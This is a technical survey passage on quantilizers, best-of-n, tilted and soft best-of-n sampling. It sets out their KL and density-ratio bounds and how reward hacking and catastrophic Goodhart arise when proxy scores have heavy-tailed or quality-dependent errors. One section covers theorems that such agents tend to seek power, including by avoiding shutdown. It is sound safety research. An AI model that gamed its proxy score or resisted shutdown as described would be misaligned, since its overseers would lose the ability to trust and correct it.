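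Kosoy treats the calculation as a game against an opponent who chooses the penalties, and the softer penalties common in machine learning can be interpreted in the same way. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) considers an agent penalized for its KL divergence from a base policy, or for one of several related measures, and works out how an imagined opponent would change the agent's reward. Against the best policy under such a penalty, the opponent lowers each action's reward by exactly its advantage over the average action, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. Choosing a penalty therefore means choosing which errors to guard against. A limit on the largest ratio guards against errors concentrated on one rare state or action.

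### Trouble in the base policy

All these guarantees are relative to the base policy, so they are worth little if the base policy is dangerous or rarely does anything useful.

Taylor also worried that ordinary actions may have enormous effects that cancel out. A chance remark or a missed train can lead to some very good consequences and some very bad ones. Her definition of cost includes only the harm, so k could be huge for behaviour that is harmless on average, and a quantilizer might keep the harm while losing the benefits.

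The best reply is that selection disturbs the balance only if the proxy score is connected to these distant effects. If it isn't, the top tenth of actions contains the same mixture of good and bad as the rest. But even a slight connection can do enough harm to outweigh the gain in score. Suppose half of all actions have a hidden effect of +100 and half of −100, while scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A 0.1-quantilizer gains 0.45 in score on average, but if 50.3% of the top tenth is harmful instead of 50%, the average hidden loss is 0.6. The reply works best for a narrow score that an agent calculates without much foresight. A superintelligent agent might predict which actions end well and which end badly, and a score based on its predictions could easily favour one kind.

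A simpler problem is that a quantilizer can make rare disasters frequent. At q = 0.01, a disaster that the base policy causes once every 100 days on average could happen every day. Measuring such a rate by running a new agent would mean letting the disasters happen. Using human behaviour as the base policy partly solves this, because there are long records of people's decisions and their results. But a real quantilizer would draw from a learned imitation of people, which may occasionally do something no person would do, and the human records contain no information about how often.

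Imitating a person more accurately doesn't necessarily help. A model that predicted one person almost perfectly would give nearly all its probability to a single action, leaving almost nothing to choose between. With a less accurate model, some of the variety among candidates comes from the model's errors rather than from differences in what people do. A base policy that imitates many different people would have more real variety. Another suggestion is to drop imitation and give more weight to actions that are likely to change the world less, but the guarantee then depends on how well that change can be measured.

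The opposite failure is a base policy that is safe but useless. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* describes an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, though not in the way a person would. It learns to imitate how people fill in the grid, but since it can't reproduce their reasoning, the imitation hardly ever solves the puzzle. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, only a q of about one in a million would make success likely, and the cost bound then allows a millionfold increase in harm. The post considers a family of penalties that includes the quantilizer's limit as an extreme case. Softer penalties in that family may let the AI solve the puzzle, but only by making some ways of filling in the grid much more likely than they are under the imitation, so there is little guarantee that it solves the puzzle as a person would. (In the theory of regret, the same shortage of good candidates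 appears as a lack of coverage.)

For Sudoku, a very small q may be acceptable, because a program can check a solution with almost no error. For other tasks, the designer can sometimes change the task so that ordinary behaviour succeeds. One proposal is to ask an agent for a single paperclip, cap the score at one, and give it access to machinery for melting and stretching steel. If a fifth of human-like attempts would then succeed, q = 0.2 is selective enough. Somebody has to be confident in advance that a safe method exists, and this approach is much less suitable for problems that nobody has solved.

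A tiny q also takes a lot of computation, because sampling one candidate from the top millionth requires about a million draws on average. A search algorithm could find a high-scoring candidate much faster, but the proof wouldn't apply because the candidate would no longer be a draw from the base policy. One possible workaround is to train the selecting system against a second system that looks for harms the first has made more likely, but this would only protect against the kinds of harm that the second system could learn to recognise.

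### Power-seeking under a uniform base policy

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in many simple environments, most reward functions favour keeping options open, for instance by avoiding shutdown. They call this seeking power. Their proof was about perfect maximisers, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the tendency also holds for quantilizers, at least when the base policy is uniform over the possible outcomes.

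They illustrate the argument with the video game *Pac-Man*. The character can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which allows six utility functions. A maximiser chooses death only in the two cases where death is worth 10. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 that starts from equal probabilities for the three endings chooses death with probability 2/3 if death ranks first, 1/3 if it ranks second, and zero if it ranks last. Survival is therefore more likely than death under four of the six utility functions, as it was for the maximiser.

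The general theorem compares a small set of outcomes with a larger set that contains n copies of it. Any utility function has many versions, one for each way of reassigning its values among the outcomes. The versions that make the agent more likely to choose from the larger set outnumber those that favor the smaller set by at least n to one. The theorem covers satisficers, quantilizers with a uniform base, best-of-n sampling with uniform draws, and even agents that minimize utility. According to Turner and Tadepalli, these rules are all "retargetable", meaning that swapping the utilities of two outcomes also swaps the agent's probabilities of choosing them.

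A human-like base policy breaks that symmetry. Suppose the base policy gives death a probability of 98% and each fruit 1%, and that q = 0.1. When death ranks last, the top 10% of probability consists of the 2% for fruit and 8% for death, so the quantilizer chooses death 80% of the time. Death is the most likely result under all six utility functions. By the same reasoning, if people very rarely take control of other people's resources, a moderate quantilizer based on them will rarely do so either, whatever its utility function.

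Once q is smaller than the base probability of every outcome, which in the example means below 0.01, the quantilizer takes the top-ranked outcome and the original pattern returns. A human-like base policy also includes some power-seeking already, because people seek power in everyday ways, such as saving money and looking after their health.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes what the theorem means. He argues that an agent acts on the values it has, so counting rearranged versions of those values reveals little about what it will do. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same counting argument, most reward functions would favour entering Dreamland. Either engineers can remove the threat simply by making this replacement, or the number of states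 is a poor guide to behaviour. Also, an agent that likes to keep its options open does not necessarily want to disempower humanity.

Thorstad criticises the 2021 theorem about optimal policies, but the Dreamland example is at least as much of a problem for the result on quantilizers. If one state is split into a thousand, a uniform base policy gives it a thousand shares instead of one, so "uniform" has no fixed meaning until somebody decides how to divide up the outcomes. The fairly modest conclusion that remains is that selecting less hard doesn't remove a bias towards whatever the larger set of outcomes contains. Any protection therefore has to come from a base policy that makes dangerous outcomes rare.

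Turner and Tadepalli also distinguish outcomes from low-level actions. A *Pac-Man* player who presses buttons at random soon dies, but one who picks a final state at random and steers towards it usually has to survive to reach it. So a quantilizer that starts from random button presses is a different case from one that starts from random plans.

### Is a quantilizer just a limited optimiser?

One forum argument concludes that quantilizers fail as a safety measure because they are in effect ordinary optimisers with a limit on how much they can output. Measured in bits, the limit is log₂(1/q), so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would correspond to an optimiser that can specify its strategy in about 7 bits, and q = 1/1,000,000 to one with about 20. The argument has two halves:

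- **The quantilizer does at least as well.** Take the best strategy that n bits can describe. If the base policy favours strategies with short descriptions, it gives this one a probability of at least 2^−(n+c), where c is some constant. A quantilizer with q = 2^−(n+c) then draws only from strategies that score at least as well.
- **The optimiser does at least as well.** Use a fixed pseudo-random generator to list strategies as if drawing them from the base policy. One of the top 2^−n should appear within roughly the first 2^n entries, and it takes about n bits to write down its position. An optimiser with slightly more than n bits can therefore specify that strategy, or a better one.

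MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs, and was not satisfied with the idea. By this argument, if a quantilizer is equivalent to such a system, it should be no more satisfactory.

However, the equivalence in scores does not extend to the hidden costs that quantilizers are meant to limit. An optimiser with a fixed list settles on one strategy, so its worst-case cost can be far higher than a quantilizer's, as with the likelihood bonus. The two designs would be much closer if the optimiser drew a new random list each time and took the highest scorer. That procedure is best-of-n sampling, which has its own cost bound.

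The constant c matters too, although theorists can often ignore a fixed number of extra bits. Each extra bit halves q and doubles the harm the guarantee allows. If c is 20, the quantilizer that matches the optimiser has a q about a million times smaller than if c were 0, so its guarantee is about a million times weaker.

The first half also assumes that the base policy gives every short description a reasonable probability, even one like "walk to a computer and type in this program". Most people would almost never type any particular dangerous program, however short. If the base policy imitates them, a strategy can have a short description and still be very unlikely, so the quantilizer may have almost no chance of choosing what the limited optimiser would. The objection does hold for a quantilizer that starts from all possible programs or plans, because even a few bits of selection could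 then pick out a dangerous strategy.

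## Exact calculations: how far each rule moves from the base policy

Best-of-n can multiply a candidate's probability by at most n, which gives its cost bound. The rest of its distribution is just as easy to calculate, because the rule uses only the order of the proxy scores, not the distances between them.

### Best-of-n from ranks

Replace each candidate's score with its quantile u, the share of the base policy that scores lower. A median draft has u = 0.5, and a draft that outscores 99% of the others has u = 0.99. Suppose for now that no two candidates tie. The quantile of a fresh draw is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the distribution of best-of-n follows in three steps:

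1. The winner's quantile is at most u only if all n draws have quantiles of at most u. This has probability uⁿ.
2. The slope of uⁿ is n·u^(n−1), so this is the density of the winner's quantile.
3. The base policy's density is 1 everywhere, so a candidate at quantile u has a density ratio of n·u^(n−1).

Under best-of-16, a median draft becomes about 2,000 times less likely than it was, a draft at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times more likely, and one at the very top becomes 16 times more likely. Three summary figures follow from the same formula:

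- **Largest density ratio:** n, reached at u = 1.
- **Win rate:** n/(n+1). Put the n draws together with the fresh draw they have to beat. Each of these n + 1 candidates is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh draw wins once in n + 1 times.
- **KL divergence:** log n − (n−1)/n. The logarithm of the density ratio is log n + (n−1)·log u, and the average of log u over the winners is −1/n.

For large n, the KL divergence is close to log n − 1. Doubling n then adds about 0.7 nats and roughly halves the chance of losing.

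### Repeated answers and ties

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula is only an upper bound when the same output can come up twice, and that n/(n+1) is likewise an upper bound on the win rate. Stiennon and colleagues, among others, had used the KL formula as if it were always exact.

Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one with probability 1/2ⁿ. The better output's probability can at most double, from 1/2 to 1, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, and the win rate never exceeds 75%. By contrast, the formulas give 1.84 nats and 94.1% at n = 16.

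The error is small when repeats are rare. If no output has a probability above δ, the KL formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ. With n = 16 and no summary more likely than 1 in 100,000, the error is less than 0.005 nats. It can be larger for short factual answers, which the model is more likely to repeat. When Beirami and colleagues gave a Google model prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was well above the true KL at around n = 20.

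A coarse grader has a similar effect, since selection can't separate candidates with the same score. In the earlier summary example, all the nonsense drafts tie for the top score, and best-of-64 makes them 47 times as likely rather than 64 times.

Many published graphs plot the benefit of selection against this KL formula. When outputs repeat, the formula overstates how far best-of-n moves from the base policy, so the real trade-off between benefit and distance is at least as good as the graphs show.

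### The quantilizer on the same scale

Without ties, a q-quantilizer has a density ratio of 1/q for every candidate with a quantile above 1 − q and zero for all others. Its win rate is the average quantile in that top slice, 1 − q/2. Every candidate it can return has the same ratio, so the KL divergence is log(1/q).

Beirami and colleagues derive the same formulas for a procedure called rewind-and-repeat, which draws candidates one at a time and returns the first whose score reaches a threshold. If a fraction q of the base policy reaches the threshold, this procedure is a q-quantilizer. Anyone who knows the threshold for a given q can therefore sample from the quantilizer exactly, in 1/q draws on average, without ranking a large batch. If the procedure stops at draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence.

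The table compares best-of-16 with three quantilizers, matched to it on a different quantity each time.

| Rule | Largest density ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 1.835 | 94.1% | 16 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/16 (same ratio) | 16 | 2.773 | 96.9% | 16 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.118 (same win rate) | 8.5 | 2.140 | 94.1% | 8.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.16 (same KL) | 6.3 | 1.835 | 92.0% | 6.3 |

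Which rule is better depends on which distance from the base policy we limit. The quantilizer wins more often when the largest ratio is fixed at 16, as it must by Taylor's optimality theorem, but best-of-16 wins more often when KL divergence is fixed at 1.835 nats.

Best-of-16 gives the highest probability ratio only to candidates at the very top, and the ratio falls gradually below them. In 36% of cases, it returns a candidate that the quantilizer with q = 1/16 would have rejected. These lower-scoring candidates reduce its KL divergence but also make it win less often. They provide little extra protection at the top, where best-of-16 returns a candidate from the top 1% of scores 14.9% of the time, compared with 16% for the quantilizer with q = 1/16 and 6.3% for the one with q = 0.16.

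A designer who fears an unknown failure among rare, high-scoring candidates should therefore limit the ratio. KL divergence averages the logarithms of the ratios, and raising a ratio from 8 to 16 adds no more to its logarithm than raising it from 1 to 2, so a few candidates can have very large ratios within a KL limit. For example, a contrived rule could return one particular disaster 16.5% of the time and otherwise copy the base policy. If the disaster's base probability were one in a million, the rule's KL divergence would be about 1.835 nats, the same as best-of-16's, but best-of-16 would return that disaster with a probability of at most 16 in a million.

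Beirami and colleagues give a different reason to limit KL divergence, which they treat as a measure of how well selection preserves the base model's other abilities. On that view, it makes sense to prefer a rule that often returns ordinary answers. They also note that rewind-and-repeat raises the score more for a given amount of computation, which is consistent with the table's last column. It reaches a 94.1% win rate in about half as many draws on average, although any single request might take far more.

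### The tilted policy

If the aim is the highest average score for a given KL divergence, neither rule is exactly optimal. The best choice is the tilted policy, which multiplies each candidate's base probability by the exponential of its score:

T(a) = P(a) × e^(U(a)/λ) / Z.

Here Z is the average of e^(U/λ) under the base policy, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature λ controls how selective the rule is. A very high temperature leaves the base policy almost unchanged, and a temperature near zero puts nearly all the probability on the top scorer.

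The proof takes one line of algebra. For any policy R,

expected score of R − λ × KL(R from P) = λ log Z − λ × KL(R from T).

The term λ log Z doesn't depend on R. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when two policies are the same, so the right-hand side is largest when R = T. No other policy with the same KL divergence from P, or a smaller one, can match T's average score. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) show in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that a policy that stays within the KL limit and scores within ε of T has a KL divergence from T of at most ε/λ.

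Developers also commonly use the left-hand side as the objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback, with the kind of penalty that Stiennon and colleagues applied. The tilted policy is the target of that training, though training may not reach it.

Unlike the quantilizer and best-of-n, the tilted policy depends on the size of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ, even though the ranking is unchanged. Depending on score size is an advantage only if the gaps between scores are meaningful.

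### Soft best-of-n

Calculating the tilted policy directly would require the score of every possible response. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) approximates it from a limited number of draws:

1. Draw n candidates from the base policy and score them.
2. Give candidate i a weight of e^(Uᵢ/λ).
3. Return one of them at random, with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all n weights.

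As λ approaches zero, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n. As λ grows, it becomes a random pick among the n draws, which is the same as a single draw from the base policy. With λ fixed and n increasing, it approaches the tilted policy. The rule is equivalent to best-of-n applied to noisy scores, where the noise added to each score is independent and follows a Gumbel distribution scaled by λ.

The density ratio of a candidate under soft best-of-n is n times its average chance of being selected when it is one of the n draws. That chance can't exceed 1, so the ratio can't exceed n at any temperature. Soft best-of-n therefore has the same worst-case cost bound as best-of-n. This limit is also why a low temperature needs many draws. If the tilted policy makes some response 1,000 times as likely as the base policy does, no rule that chooses among 16 draws can reproduce the tilted policy.

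For scores between 0 and 1, the paper proves that the KL divergence of the tilted policy from soft best-of-n is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially. With n = 16, this bound is 0.09 nats at λ = 0.5 and 2.3 nats at λ = 0.2, which guarantees very little. Getting the bound below 0.1 nats takes about 370 draws at λ = 0.2 and about 55,000 at λ = 0.1. The paper also proves that, in general, the error can't shrink faster than 1/n.

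Soft best-of-n gives the designer two settings, n and the temperature, instead of just n. These guarantees don't cover how people tune the temperature in practice.

### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

For win rate, ordinary best-of-n is almost impossible to improve on. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, start from the fact that a policy's win rate is its average quantile. The theorem about tilting then applies with quantiles in place of scores, so the policy with the highest win rate for its KL divergence has density ratios proportional to e^(cu), where the constant c sets the selectivity. Its win rate is

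1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c.

They compare this optimum with best-of-n at the same KL divergence, assuming no ties. The gap in win rate is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimum about 67.6%. At 1.835 nats, best-of-16 wins 94.12% of the time and the optimum 94.13%. The quantilizer wins 92.0% at that divergence, about two percentage points less than either.

Gui and colleagues defend win rate as the goal because comparing two answers shows which one people prefer but does not set a scale for how much better it is. They accept that win rate is the wrong goal when scores have a meaningful scale, since it counts a narrow win and a large one equally.

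On average score, best-of-n can fall well short. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three possible outputs:

| Output | Score | Base policy | Best-of-4 | Tilted policy at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.016 | 75% | 32% | 47% |
| Slightly better | 0.164 | 20% | 50% | 19% |
| Much better | 0.820 | 5% | 19% | 34% |

Both policies are 0.42 nats from the base policy, but best-of-4 has an average score of 0.24 and the tilted policy 0.32. The base policy averages 0.09, so best-of-4 achieves about two-thirds of the gain possible at this distance. It shifts much of the probability to the middle output, which ranks above the poor one but is hardly any better. In this example, best-of-n comes close to the best trade-off only at around n = 50, because by then it nearly always returns the top output.

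Best-of-n multiplies probabilities by n·u^(n−1) and tilting multiplies them by an exponential of the score, so the two policies agree only if log u rises linearly with the score. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, for continuous scores, this requires the shortfall below the highest score to follow an exponential distribution. Each equal step down from the highest score then cuts the share of candidates still below by the same factor. The three-output example does not meet this condition, because one rare output scores far above the rest.

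*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives an approximate match between tilting and best-of-n under what it calls strong assumptions. The matching temperature falls roughly as 1/√(2 log n), so halving it would require raising n to the fourth power, for example from 10 to 10,000.

### Long texts and texts with memory

Yang and colleagues showed that, in one setting, best-of-n approaches the best tradeoff between score and KL divergence even when the scores have no special distribution. They consider sequences of m tokens (words or pieces of words), each drawn independently from the same distribution, and score each sequence by summing its tokens' scores. They let n grow as e^(mδ), where δ is the KL budget per token. As m increases, the average score per token under best-of-n approaches that under the tilted policy, and the KL divergence between the two policies, divided by m, goes to zero.

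High averages become exponentially rare as sequences get longer. If about one sequence in e^(mδ) reaches some average score, then e^(mδ) draws will typically include about one such sequence, and rarely one with a much higher average. The tilted policy with a KL budget of mδ concentrates on the same average.

The theorem keeps the budget per token fixed, so the number of candidates it requires grows exponentially with the length of the text. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token text requires about 22,000 candidates and a 1,000-token text more than 10⁴³. At practical values of n, the budget per token shrinks as texts get longer. The theorem's conclusion also concerns only divergence per token, so the total divergence could still grow with length.

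Their numerical trials are more encouraging for ordinary settings. With randomly generated probabilities and scores over more than 1,000 outputs, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the tilted policy stayed within 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats. These trials don't contradict the three-output example, because random scores seldom include one output far ahead of the others.

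Independent tokens are a poor model of language, where each word depends on those before it. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to Markov sources, in which the next token depends on a fixed number of previous ones. The score can now also depend on neighbouring stretches of text, so it can include a penalty on repetition, for example. With n = e^(mδ), the divergence per token still goes to zero. The earlier result therefore holds without independent tokens, but it still requires a score that adds up from local parts. This excludes a grader that judges whether a whole summary is misleading.

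### Movement and harm

None of these formulas contains the true value. The win rate is the probability of beating a fresh draw *on the proxy score*, so best-of-16 would have the same 94.1% if its grader gave the highest scores to the worst summaries. In the running summary example, changing the reader's mark for the nonsense drafts from 0 to 10 would turn a very bad result into a very good one without changing any density ratio.

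A policy that reaches the same proxy score with less KL divergence can still have a lower true value. In that example, a quantilizer with q = 1/4 and a tilted policy with λ = 2 both have an average proxy score of 6.28. The tilted policy is slightly closer to the base policy, at 0.28 nats compared with 0.31, but its average true value is 5.4, compared with 5.9 for the quantilizer. Tilting responds to the size of the scores, and the nonsense has the largest score, so tilting makes it 8.5 times as likely as it is under the base policy. The quantilizer makes it only 4 times as likely.

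If the true value is bounded, the KL divergence from the base policy limits how much harm selection can do, but the limit isn't very useful. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard inequality to show that selection can't raise the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 by more than √(KL/2). The same inequality limits a fall. For best-of-16, it allows a change of 0.96, almost the whole scale. An exact calculation from the density ratios lowers the limit to 0.78. For a quantilizer with q = 0.16, which has the same KL divergence, the exact limit is 0.84.

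KL divergence also doesn't show how the text has changed. Gui and colleagues trained a small language model with several methods and found that the estimated KL divergence did not reflect large differences in answer length. Some versions had win rates similar to that of a model trained to imitate best-of-n but wrote answers nearly twice as long.

The results about approaching the tilted policy need the same caution, because the policy can be tilted by either the proxy score or the true value. Aminian and colleagues distinguish the two, and a designer can use only the one tilted by the proxy. In the summary example with λ = 1, that policy has an average true value of 4.5, compared with 5.2 for the base policy. Soft best-of-n at that temperature has an average true value of 5.2 when n = 1 and ends up near 4.5 as n grows and it approximates the proxy-tilted policy almost perfectly.

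## Probability models of proxy error: when more selection stops helping

From the density ratios, a designer can work out how often a rule returns candidates of each rank. Predicting the true value also requires knowing how good the candidates at each rank are. Write v(u) for the average true value of candidates at quantile u of the proxy score. If no scores tie, the expected true value of a q-quantilizer is the plain average of v(u) over the top fraction q. For best-of-n it is

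∫ v(u) × n·u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis of best-of-n on this formula. (This is Cheng Gui, not the Gui of the win-rate paper.) As n grows, the weight n·u^(n−1) shifts towards the highest scores. At n = 64, 47% of the winners already come from the top 1% of scores, so whether further selection helps depends on the top end of v. A probability model of the proxy's error can be used to predict the shape of v there.

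### Normal error and the winner's curse

In the mildest case, the score is the sum of the true value and an independent error, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Because the two have the same distribution, each contributes half of the score on average, so a candidate with score s has an expected true value of s/2.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. The scores here have a standard deviation of √2, so best-of-100 has an expected score of 2.51 × √2 = 3.55 and an expected true value of 1.77.

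| n | Expected proxy score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 |

The error averages zero across the base policy but 1.77 among best-of-100 winners. Economists call this effect in auctions the winner's curse. When bidders estimate the value of the same item, the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated it, so the winner overpays.

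The winner's curse alone doesn't make true value collapse under hard selection, although *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* attributes the collapse to it. A designer who took the scores of the same 100 candidates at face value would get half the value they expected. But correcting for the curse halves every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so nobody could have made a better choice.

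Noisier scores slow the gains from selection but don't reverse them. If the error has variance 9 instead of 1, best-of-1,000 has an expected score of 10.25 and an expected true value of only 1.03, but increasing n or decreasing q still raises the expected true value.

The same holds for many other independent errors. Gui and colleagues prove that v never falls, whatever the distribution of true values, if the error's density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. The normal distribution is an example. They also prove that for any independent error in their setting that fails this condition, v falls somewhere for some pair of true values.

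### A rare flaw that outscores everything

Now suppose a fraction p = 0.001 of candidates have a flaw that gives them a true value of −1 and puts them at the top of the ranking. The score ranks all the others correctly, and their true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Best-of-n avoids the flaw only if none of its n draws has it, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In that case, the winner's true value averages n/(n+1). The expected true value is therefore

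(1 − p)ⁿ × n/(n+1) − [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ].

To find the peak, add 1 to this expression, which turns it into (1 − p)ⁿ × (2n+1)/(n+1). One more draw multiplies that quantity by

(1 − p) × [1 + 1/((n+2)(2n+1))].

The extra draw helps as long as this factor exceeds 1, which happens when (n+2)(2n+1) is below (1 − p)/p = 999. The product is 23 × 43 = 989 at n = 21 and 24 × 45 = 1,080 at n = 22, so a 22nd draw helps but a 23rd does harm. For small p, the best n is roughly 1/√(2p).

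A quantilizer with q of at least p returns the flaw with probability p/q, so it reaches the k/q cost bound exactly. Its expected true value is

1 − 2p/q − (q − p)²/(2q(1 − p)).

| Largest density ratio | Best-of-n | Quantilizer with q = 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.890 | 0.931 |
| 22 | 0.914 | 0.934 |
| 100 | 0.801 | 0.796 |
| 1,000 | −0.265 | −1.000 |

The quantilizer does slightly better than best-of-n when well tuned, but much worse when it selects far too hard. Its best setting is about q = 0.063, or roughly 2√p, where its true value is 0.938. At a ratio of 22, both rules return the flaw about 2.2% of the time, and the quantilizer does better because its other picks are better. At a ratio of 1,000, the quantilizer always returns the flaw, whereas best-of-1,000 still has a 37% chance of drawing no flawed candidate.

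Soft best-of-n can also avoid this flaw, but only if the flawed candidates' scores aren't too high. If they score just above 1, soft best-of-1,000 with a temperature of 0.045 has an expected true value of about 0.91, nearly the same as best-of-22, but it needs about 45 times as many samples. If they score 2, a single flawed candidate outweighs all the others combined, and soft best-of-1,000 does as badly as ordinary best-of-1,000. The other two rules use only the ranking, so the size of the flawed candidates' scores doesn't affect them.

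Gui and colleagues prove a limit on what testing at small n can reveal about a flaw like this. If two versions of v agree everywhere except in the top fraction δ, the expected true values of best-of-n differ by at most nδ times the range of true values. Here the flaw lowers the expected true value of best-of-10 from 0.909 to 0.890, a drop that an experimenter could easily attribute to noise. A flaw affecting one candidate in a million would move the peak to about n = 700. So even a smoothly rising curve does not rule out a fall at some n beyond those tested.

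### Heavy-tailed error and KL limits

Proxy error can also be dangerous without any distinct flaw, if very large errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Power laws and the log-normal distribution are heavy-tailed, and the normal distribution is light-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether limiting KL divergence from the base policy protects against such errors. They prove that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the base policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the true value is light-tailed, such a small divergence can barely change its average. The average score can therefore go to infinity while the average true value ends up no higher than under the base policy,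 which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

The construction is simple:

1. Pick a very high score t.
2. Copy the base policy most of the time, but with probability c/t return a response that scores above t.
3. Each of these responses scores at least t, so together they add at least c to the average score.
4. The KL cost is about c/t times the logarithm of the density ratio. For a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t rises.

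Suppose, for example, that one response in t³ scores above t. With c = 10, the policy looks like this:

| t | Chance of a response above t | Gain in average score | KL divergence (nats) | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 10⁷ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 10¹³ |

For comparison, best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 1.835 nats. This method fails with normally distributed scores, because the logarithm of the ratio grows like t² and the KL divergence rises with t.

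The result doesn't require the error to be independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues extend it to language models, where the score depends only on the finished text. The result shows that these policies exist within the limit, but it doesn't show that training will find one. They point out that the outcome depends on how training goes, and that a bounded or light-tailed score rules the problem out.

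They also prove that if the error X is light-tailed and independent of the true value V, and V has no upper limit, then the tilted policy's average true value rises without limit as the temperature λ falls. The policy multiplies each candidate's probability by e^((V+X)/λ), which is e^(V/λ) × e^(X/λ). Because X is independent of V, the second factor favours no true value over any other, so the policy tilts towards true value just as if the designer could measure it. This requires e^(X/λ) to have a finite average. For a heavy-tailed error, that average is infinite at every temperature. For an error whose tail falls exactly exponentially, it is infinite at low temperatures, so the theorem needs a slightly lighter tail than its wording suggests.

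Quantilizers and best-of-n can't follow the policy in the table, since they would need a density ratio of ten million or more. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that the expected score under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n for a class of scores that includes many heavy-tailed ones but not power laws. It concludes that best-of-n avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart. This result limits only the proxy score, and a candidate with a modest score can still be bad.

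Limiting the density ratio doesn't preserve the benefits of selection either. Kwa and colleagues consider a policy that draws at random from the candidates scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. They assume that the error is independent of the true value and heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense), and that the true value has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. Under these assumptions, the expected true value returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises.

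The reason is easiest to see when the true value can only be 0 or 1. A score of s means an error of s for a bad candidate and s − 1 for a good one. The odds that the candidate is good therefore depend on how much likelier the smaller error is. Here is the chance that a candidate is good, starting from 50%, for a standard normal error, a Laplace error (whose tails fall exponentially) with scale 1 and a Student-t error (whose tails follow a power law) with 3 degrees of freedom:

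| Proxy score | Normal | Laplace | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

With a power-law tail, an error of 100 is hardly less likely than an error of 99, so a score of 100 provides almost no evidence of quality. Gui and colleagues prove that the same three outcomes occur whenever the true value is bounded and the error is independent of it. As n grows, the true value under best-of-n approaches its maximum with normal error, levels off with Laplace error, and falls back to the base average with Student-t error.

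How soon the fall begins depends mainly on how heavy the error's tail is. In the 0-or-1 example, the best n is 5 for a Student-t error with 1 degree of freedom, 11 with 3, and 22 to 24 with 5. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changes these values. The fall can also be very slow. In simulations up to n = 512, an error with 30 degrees of freedom produced no downturn, although the theorem guarantees one eventually.

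### Errors that depend on quality

Independent errors can cancel the benefit of selection, but they can't take the true value below the base average in the limit. The true value can end up below that average only if errors are larger for worse candidates, and then even normally distributed errors are enough.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study questions whose answers are either right or wrong, and assume that the scores within each group of answers are normally distributed. If right answers have a higher average score but wrong answers have more widely spread scores, accuracy first rises with n and then falls towards zero. The averages matter most when n is small, but when n is large the best-scoring wrong answer tends to beat the best-scoring right one, because the group with more variable scores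 produces more extreme ones.

They estimate that the two top scores draw level at

n* = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

Suppose that half of all answers are right, that right answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and that wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.25. Then n* is e⁸, or about 3,000, which is far above the best n. Calculated directly, accuracy peaks at about 74% near n = 30 and falls to about 58% by n = 10,000. The estimate n* is also very sensitive to the gap between the standard deviations. Doubling that gap, from 0.25 to 0.5, cuts n* to about 7.

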